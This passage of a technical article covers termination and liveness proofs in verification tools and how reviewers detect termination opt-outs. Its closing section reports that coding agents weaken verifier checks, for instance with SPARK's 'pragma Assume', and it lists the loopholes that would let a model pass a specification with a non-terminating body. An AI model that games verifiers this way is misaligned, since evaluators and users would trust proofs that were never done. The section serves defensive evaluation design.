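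To connect this formula to executable code, the developer writes the controller twice. The exec function `step` takes the desired state, the reply to the last request and the controller's local state. It returns a new local state and at most one new request. The spec function `m_step` does the same with mathematical values, and a postcondition links the two:

```
fn step(d: &ZKD, r: Resp, s: ZKS) -> (res: (ZKS, Req))
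    ensures
        res@ == ZKControllerModel::m_step(d@, r@, s@)
```

The `@` converts a Rust value into its mathematical counterpart. The developer then proves the temporal formula for `m_step`, combined with a model of the network, the Kubernetes servers, other controllers and crashes. Since each completed call to `step` matches one step of the model, the formula also holds for the program, provided the model of the environment is accurate and Anvil's trusted code calls `step` as the model describes.

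Proving this link took 172, 290 and 201 lines for the three controllers that Sun and colleagues verified, while proving liveness took between 5,211 and 7,245 lines for each.

| | IronFleet | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Verified programs | 2 distributed systems | 3 controllers |
| Lines of executable code | 5,114 | 3,940 |
| Lines of proof | 39,253 | 23,975 |
| Lines of proof for liveness | 9,962 | 19,535 |
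| Effort | 3.7 person-years, including the method | about 2.5 person-months per controller |

The liveness figures leave out shared libraries, which in Anvil's case contain another 5,353 lines of reusable lemmas.

With Verus' opt-out attribute, a `step` whose body is `loop { }` would satisfy the postcondition that links it to the model. The spec function `m_step` always has a value, so the model would still reach the desired state while the real controller hung. Verus' lint on exec code guards against this if everything that `step` calls returns. In the simplified controller that Sun and colleagues print, `step` is one `match` with a short branch for each local state, so a reviewer can also confirm termination by reading it.

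Anvil calls `step` in a loop until one pass of corrections is complete, and then schedules the next pass. The loop for a single pass should end, and Sun and colleagues prove on the model that it does. They work backwards, using the rule that a local state leads to the end of the pass if all its successors do. Among other things about the environment, the proof assumes that crashes eventually stop, though any number may happen first. Otherwise, the controller could crash partway through every pass.

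Tests on the verified controllers later found one liveness bug, which came from an assumption about the environment. The trusted description of ZooKeeper, the service that one controller manages, left out a misconfiguration in which ZooKeeper runs but refuses writes. In that state, the controller failed to update ZooKeeper's membership and so could not continue with its remaining steps. Sun and colleagues added a configuration check, corrected the description and repaired the proof.

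### Specifications over infinite traces

In *Verifying non-terminating programs with IO in F\**, Andrici, Winterhalter and colleagues set out to specify the behavior of programs that run forever, with the goal of verifying a web server. F\*'s `Dv` effect is not enough for this, because a main loop of type `Dv False` could serve the right files, serve the wrong ones or do nothing.

Their specifications therefore describe a trace, which is the series of input and output events in a run. For terminating code, the trace is a finite list. One of their examples, with other names, measures the contents of a file:

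```
let count_chars (file:file_descr)
  : IO nat (requires is_open file)
           (ensures one_read file)
  = length (read file)
```

The precondition requires the program to have opened `file` earlier and not closed it since. The postcondition `one_read` requires the function to add exactly one event, which reads some string from `file`, and to return the length of that string.

An infinite run has no result and no last event. Andrici and colleagues represent its events as a function from natural numbers to events, so a specification can refer to any event by its index. They build loops with an operator called `iter`. On each pass, the loop body returns either a final result or the argument for the next pass. A matching operator, `w_iter`, computes the loop's specification from that of its body. It adds a silent step between passes, so even a loop that runs forever without input or output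 has an infinite trace.

Specifications in this style have to cover both finite and infinite runs, which can make the formulas that F* sends to the solver grow exponentially. In a web server, though, usually only the main loop runs forever, so Andrici and colleagues define two effects. The simpler one covers terminating code and is easier to verify automatically. The other also allows infinite runs, and F* can convert code from the first effect to the second when the main loop calls it.

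The paper describes this as work in progress. Safety properties of the server's loop body had been proved in the terminating effect, but that proof had not yet been extended to the endless loop. The infinite specifications had been tested only on properties of finite prefixes, not yet on liveness.

A logic for CakeML, a language in the ML family with a verified compiler, can already prove facts about a complete infinite output. Åman Pohjola, Rostedt and Myreen (2019), in *Characteristic Formulae for Liveness Properties of Non-Terminating CakeML Programs*, demonstrate it with a program that prints the letter y forever:

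```
fun yes () = (put_line "y"; yes ());
```

The postcondition for `yes` is that it never terminates and prints the line "y" forever. The proof starts with an automatic transformation that rewrites `yes` as the endless repetition of a function that prints one line and returns. The user then uses the ordinary rules for terminating code to prove what each call prints, and shows that the outputs joined together form the required stream.

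The transformation works only for tail-recursive functions, in which the recursive call is the last action. Åman Pohjola and colleagues consider this a minor restriction, because most other endless recursion runs out of stack space.

Åman Pohjola, Myreen and Tanaka (2025), in *A Hoare Logic for Diverging Programs*, formalize a simplified version in the proof assistant Isabelle. They define the output of an endless run as the limit of what the program has printed after each step. For `yes`, that limit is an infinite list. A program that prints "y" once and then loops silently produces a list with one entry, so it does not meet the specification of `yes`.

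The Isabelle logic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and complete, meaning that it can prove every true statement of the form it covers. The CakeML logic is sound but not complete. However, the Isabelle logic handles a much smaller language, which has assignments, printing, conditionals and `while` loops but no functions.

### Keeping the opt-out on the outermost loop

IronFleet, Anvil, the F* web server and `yes` all repeat a short piece of terminating code. They support a practical rule for programs that should run forever: put the opt-out on the outermost loop and prove that each step terminates. In Dafny, this looks as follows:

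```
method Serve(start: State)
  decreases *
{
  var s := start;
  while true
    decreases *
  { s := Step(s); }
}
```

`Step` should not have a `decreases *` clause, so that Dafny checks termination for every loop and recursive call in it. If someone adds `decreases *` to `Step` later, `Serve` still verifies, because its own `decreases *` allows it to call methods that may not terminate. A reviewer therefore has to check the declaration of `Step` as well.

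In Why3, `Step` should be a separate top-level function, since a `diverges` clause on `Serve` would also cover its local functions. In F*, `Step` needs an effect that guarantees termination, and the default state effects do not. In Verus, the reviewer has to check everything that `Step` calls.

The rule also suits interpreters. If each step executes one instruction, it terminates even when the interpreted program loops forever.

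### A step that waits for a lock

`Step` may need a lock held by another thread. If it waits in a loop, as the spin lock in Verus does, no measure decreases, and the programmer has to put an opt-out inside the step. If it instead calls an external locking function, it passes the termination check but can still hang, because all four tools assume by default that such a function returns.

Any call that waits for the outside world has this problem. IronFleet's rules, for example, allow a step to make one blocking receive, which waits for a packet. IronKV relies on hosts to resend unacknowledged messages. If an outgoing message were lost and the host then waited for a packet without a time limit, the host might never reach the action that resends it.

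The CakeML logic has one outcome for a program that runs forever and another for a foreign call that never returns, so the specification of `yes` excludes a program stuck in such a call. The proof still depends on the user's model of the foreign function.

The usual repair is to try once in each step:

```
if self.try_lock() {
    // do the work and release the lock
}
// otherwise return and try again in the next step
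```

The waiting now happens in the outermost loop, where the opt-out belongs. Hawblitzel and colleagues design their protocol actions the same way. A host that holds the lock passes it on, and a host without it does nothing, so neither has to wait for the action to become possible. The repair is harder if `Step` needs the lock halfway through its work, because the programmer then has to store the unfinished work in the state and return, and the loop invariant has to allow for states with unfinished work.

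Even after the repair, the thread may never get the lock. Proving that it eventually will requires an assumption about scheduling. Anvil mostly assumes weak fairness, under which an action that stays possible eventually occurs. This is too weak for a busy lock, because other threads may keep taking and releasing it, so that it never stays free and this thread fails at every attempt.

Sun and colleagues had the same problem in Kubernetes. A built-in controller may update the same object as a verified one, and if the updates conflict, only one succeeds. The verified controller's update could fail every time, so the proof assumes that the built-in controller eventually stops updating the object until the verified controller has succeeded. For the lock, the programmer could assume that every holder releases it and that waiting threads get it in turn, but a decreasing measure for `Step` doesn't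 prove either assumption.

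## Finding termination opt-outs in a code base

Someone who receives a verified program usually gets the source code and a success message, such as "1 verified, 0 errors" for the first sample program in Verus' guide. A function that never terminates wouldn't increase the error count if it had the opt-out attribute, so the message doesn't show whether the author proved termination.

### Dafny's audit command

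Dafny has a command for listing what a proof leaves open, `dafny audit`, which arrived with version 4.0. Dafny (2023) gave the reason for it: assumptions can be scattered throughout a program, and some are implicit. According to Dafny's reference manual, the command reports:

- methods marked `decreases *`
- definitions that contain an `assume` statement
- declarations marked `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}`
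- `{:extern}` declarations with a precondition or postcondition
- loops and `forall` statements without a body
- declarations with a postcondition but no body

For the square root example, the audit should therefore list both `Isqrt` and `Side`. The entry for `{:verify false}` also matters for termination, because Dafny skips the proof of a declaration with this attribute. Such a method can contain `while true { }` without `decreases *`, and its callers don't need `decreases *` either.

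The manual's list includes neither `{:termination false}` nor `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination`, the two waivers for traits. The command may still report them, since the manual describes it as under development and the list could be out of date. Auditing the `Library` and `App` modules from the trait example would show whether it does. A reviewer can also delete the waiver and run Dafny again. Dafny rejects each class that depended on the waiver, with an error that names the class and the trait, as its FAQ shows.

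External methods are a more serious gap:

```
method {:extern} WaitForLock()
```

No entry in the list covers `WaitForLock`. The entry for external declarations applies only to those with a precondition or postcondition, and the entry for missing bodies applies only to those with a postcondition. Dafny still lets every caller assume that `WaitForLock` returns. Because this assumption isn't written in any clause, a reviewer has to collect the external methods separately and check whether each one can block.

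Since version 4.7.0, Dafny has shown some warnings about external code in ordinary runs that previously appeared only in the audit. According to Dafny's release notes, one concerns imported declarations with postconditions and another external functions without a body. The flags `--allow-external-contracts` and `--allow-external-function` silence them, so a build log without these warnings is weak evidence that the code has no such declarations until someone has checked the build's flags.

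The audit exits with code 0 even when it finds something. A build server that looks only at the exit code will therefore let a new star through. The `--compare-report` option solves this:

```
dafny audit Roots.dfy --report-file:audit.md
dafny audit Roots.dfy --report-file:audit.md --compare-report
```

The first command writes a report, which someone reads and stores with the source. The second runs on every build and fails if a new report would differ from the stored one. If a programmer later adds `decreases *` to a method, the build fails until someone has reviewed the change.

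The audit command resolves names and types but doesn't run the verifier, so a recursive method whose measure fails to decrease can pass a clean audit. Only `dafny verify` rejects that method, and by default it verifies only the files on its command line. Suppose `Main.dfy` includes `Roots.dfy`, where the loop in `Isqrt` is missing its increment. Then `dafny verify Main.dfy` can succeed, because it uses the contract of `Isqrt` without checking the body. The option `--verify-included-files` extends the check to included files, except those that the build marks as libraries. With `--no-verify`, a programmer can build and run the program without any proof. A reviewer therefore needs the verification and build commands and the project file as well as the source.

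### Verus' list of assumptions and the `--no-cheating` flag

Verus' guide lists the ways a program can introduce assumptions: `assume` statements, axioms, assumed specifications for exec functions, and the attribute `external`. The list doesn't include `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`, which is consistent because that attribute gives the solver no new fact to use in a proof. But a reviewer who rules out every item on the list can still have a program that hangs.

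Verus also has a flag, `--no-cheating`, for rejecting proofs that take shortcuts. The guide's chapter on the command line has a page only for another option, `--record`, so it doesn't settle whether `--no-cheating` covers the termination attribute. Two small files can:

```
// control.rs
proof fn control() ensures false { assume(false); }

// spin.rs
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn spin() { loop { } }
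```

Verus accepts both `control.rs` and `spin.rs` without the flag. If it rejects `control.rs` with the flag but still accepts `spin.rs`, the flag has an effect but does not cover termination. A third file with the attribute at the top of the crate would test the inherited form.

Whatever the flag does, a reviewer can delete the attribute and verify again. Verus will then report the loops and recursive functions that lack a measure. Errors at spin locks are expected, but an error at a loop over an array probably means that a programmer switched the check off for a whole crate because of one function and forgot about it.

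Deleting the attribute reveals nothing about functions marked `external_body`, because Verus doesn't process their bodies, as Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains.

### Probes for F* and Why3

F* and Why3 both infer whether a function may diverge, so a reviewer can make them disclose it. The method is to write a small function that must terminate and have it call the one in question. In F*, a probe for `side` looks like this:

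```
let probe (n:nat) : Tot nat = side n
```

F* accepts `probe` only if `side` is total. It rejects the call if `side` has the effect `Dv`, `ST` or `ML`, even if the programmer left out the result type and F* inferred the effect.

F* does not warn about `Dv`, because `Dv` is an ordinary part of a type. It does warn when a module defines a constant by running an effectful computation, and the reviewer should look for that warning. The function `side10`, which uses the constant `root10`, would pass the probe, and the warning is the only sign of the problem. The reviewer should build everything from scratch, since a build that reuses earlier results may not repeat its warnings.

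The same probe works in Why3:

```
let probe (n: int) : int
  requires { n >= 0 }
= side n
```

If `side` may diverge, Why3 issues a warning for `probe` and generates a "termination" goal that cannot be proved. This should happen even if `[@vc:divergent]` hides the divergence in `side`, provided that the attribute doesn't remove the inferred effect.

Why3 can also print the warning when every goal holds, as it does for `pick`, so a reviewer needs to read the code before treating a warning with no failed goal as a defect.

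A probe is useless in Verus, which would accept it whatever `side` does. In Dafny, a probe gives no information beyond the signature, which already includes `decreases *`, and it passes even if the nontermination comes through a trait waiver.

### What a text search misses

Searching the source for the opt-outs by name is an alternative to the audit, but it is error-prone even for Dafny's star. In `grep`, an unescaped star means "any number of the preceding character", so the pattern `decreases *` matches every `decreases` clause in the program. A search for the literal text `decreases *` misses `decreases*` and clauses with the star on the next line, which are equally valid because Dafny ignores white space and comments between tokens. The audit avoids both problems because it works on the parsed program.

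A search can also match an attribute that has no effect. Dafny does not check whether an attribute suits the declaration it is attached to, and its manual warns that misspellings may go unnoticed. For example, a search would find `{:termination false}` on a method, where it has no documented purpose and might not waive any check.

In Verus, the opt-out can be in a different file from the code it affects. If `lib.rs` begins with

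```
#![verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
```

then `isqrt` can loop forever in `roots.rs`, where a search finds nothing. The search has to cover every enclosing module and the source of every library that the program calls.

For much F* code, there is no opt-out to find, because state effects and Pulse's `stt` include divergence without naming it. A library can also give `Dv` a new name:

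```
effect Quick (a:Type) = Dv a
```

A function of type `nat -> Quick nat` then looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read that line. The `Tot` probe still rejects it.

The default assumption that an external function returns has no keyword either, so the search has to be for the external declarations themselves.

| Tool | What the tool can reveal | What someone still has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | stars, through `dafny audit` | external methods; traits with a waiver |
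| F* | `Dv` and larger effects, through a `Tot` probe | warnings about constants; each `assume val` |
| Why3 | divergence, through `diverges` or a probe | each `val`; custom variant relations; `[@vc:divergent]` next to a variant |
| Verus | loops and recursion without a measure, once the attribute is gone | external functions; calls through traits |

### Why3's smoke detector

Why3's smoke detector looks for proofs that succeed only because their assumptions contradict each other. After a prover proves a goal, the detector runs the prover again with the same assumptions and the opposite conclusion. If this second proof also succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory, and the original proof is little evidence that the goal holds.

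This is relevant to termination because the facts a verifier assumes after an endless loop are often contradictory. The postcondition of `answer` can be proved only from such a contradiction, so the detector should raise an alarm.

It also raises an alarm for loops that do end. Issue 629 in Inria's tracker gives a function that counts to 10 inside a `while true` loop and leaves it with `break`. Splitting the function's proof gives two goals for the code after the loop. One covers the exit through `break`, where the count is 10, and the other covers a normal exit, where the loop condition is false. The normal exit is impossible, so its goal has contradictory assumptions, which trigger the alarm even though the function is correct and terminates.

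WhyML has a keyword, `absurd`, for code that execution cannot reach, and earlier issues had already recorded false alarms in such code. The user who filed issue 629 points out that `absurd` would be wrong here anyway, because execution does reach the line after the loop through `break`. The user asks whether Why3 should generate no goals for the normal exit of a `while true` loop.

That change would remove the false alarm, but it would also remove the true one. The loop in `answer` has the same form, so there would be no goal after it for the detector to test. Reviewers would then depend entirely on the `diverges` clause and the termination goal, which are the better evidence in any case, as these loops show:

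| Loop | Assumptions at the normal exit | Alarm expected | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while true` in `answer` | `true` is false | yes | never |
| `while true` with `break` at 10 | `true` is false | yes | always |
| `fast_exp` with the condition `q >= 0` | q < 0 and q ≥ 0 | yes | never |
| multiplication with an emptied body | `ctr` equals `x` | no | only if `x` is 0 |

The detector helps most with the third loop. If a programmer replaced the variant of `fast_exp` with `diverges`, no goal would fail because of the wrong condition, and the alarm would be the only hint of a bug. The last loop hangs for every positive `x` but raises no alarm, because the prover cannot rule out its exit condition. The detector finds exit conditions that contradict the invariant, but a loop can run forever even if its exit condition is consistent with the invariant.

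*Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes a related technique for Dafny, which computes which parts of a program its proof uses. A goal that this analysis leaves uncovered has a vacuous proof, and an uncovered statement is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification. The analysis should flag the Dafny version of `Answer`, because the postcondition holds however `r` is set. It should not flag `Caller`, which uses the postcondition of `Answer` in the normal way, even though the call never returns.

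### Proofs written by language models

A language model that gets credit whenever a verifier accepts its file can earn it by proving the specification or by weakening the check. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Prover Is the Judge* that coding agents weaken the check in SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada, much as they game test suites. The pipeline he describes used an instruction file to ban `pragma Assume`, a statement that adds an unproved fact, and to class any use of it as a blocking defect.

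Vaughan also gives a script that runs after each of the agent's edits and stops the work if the text `pragma Assume` appears in the source. The text search is case-sensitive, so it would miss `pragma assume`, which means the same thing in Ada.

Nobody appears to have published how often models use termination opt-outs. DafnyBench, AutoVerus, AlphaVerus and the 2025 vericoding benchmark all rely on a verifier to judge model output. Their scores are evidence about termination only if the evaluation also rejects opt-outs or the task gives the model no way to use them.

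How much room a model has to avoid proving termination depends on what it may write. In DafnyBench and AutoVerus, the code already exists and the model supplies only the proof annotations. It cannot add an endless loop to the program, although it may be able to waive the termination proof for a loop whose measure it can't find. In AlphaVerus and the vericoding benchmark, the model also writes the code, so it could answer any specification with a body that never terminates.

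Suppose an evaluator fixes the contract of `isqrt` and lets the model write only the body. Leaving aside general waivers such as `assume`, the tools then differ:

| Tool | Can an endless body pass? |
|---|---|
| Dafny | no, because the method would need a star in its contract |
| F* | not if the type says `Tot`; yes, with no opt-out at all, under a state effect or in Pulse |
| Why3 | yes, with `[@vc:divergent]` in the body |
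| Verus | yes, if the model can add the attribute to the function or the crate |

Older versions of Verus, which did not check termination by default, would accept the non-terminating body even without the attribute, so the version a benchmark uses also matters.

In Dafny, the protection disappears if the model can edit the contract and the evaluator compares only preconditions and postconditions, since `decreases *` is neither. One remedy is for the evaluator to keep a caller of its own in a separate file:

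```
method Check(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := Isqrt(n);
}
```

`Check` has no `decreases *` clause, so Dafny rejects it if the model's `Isqrt` has one, under the rule for callers in Dafny's *Specifications*. The evaluator has to name both files on the command line, or Dafny will assume the contract of `Isqrt` without verifying it. In Verus, a caller like `Check` doesn't show whether `Isqrt` opts out of termination checking, but the evaluator can remove the opt-out attribute from the submission and verify it again.

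Banning every suspicious construct by name can backfire, because some reference solutions contain them. In the copy of DafnyBench on Hugging Face, two neighbouring programs write out by hand the check that Dafny performs on a loop. Condensed into one, they look roughly like this:

```
r := *; i := *;
assume i <= y && r == x + i;
if i < y {
  var t := y - i;
  r := r + 1; i := i + 1;
  // the invariant holds again,
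  // and y - i is less than t
  assume false;
}
```

The stars in the first line give the variables arbitrary values, and the first `assume` restricts them to states that satisfy the invariant. The variable `t` records the measure at the start of the pass. The final `assume false` ends the analysis of that branch, since one arbitrary pass is enough for the check. A filter that rejected every `assume` would reject these programs even if a model had not changed them. An evaluator can avoid that by comparing each submission with the original file and rejecting only the waivers the model added.
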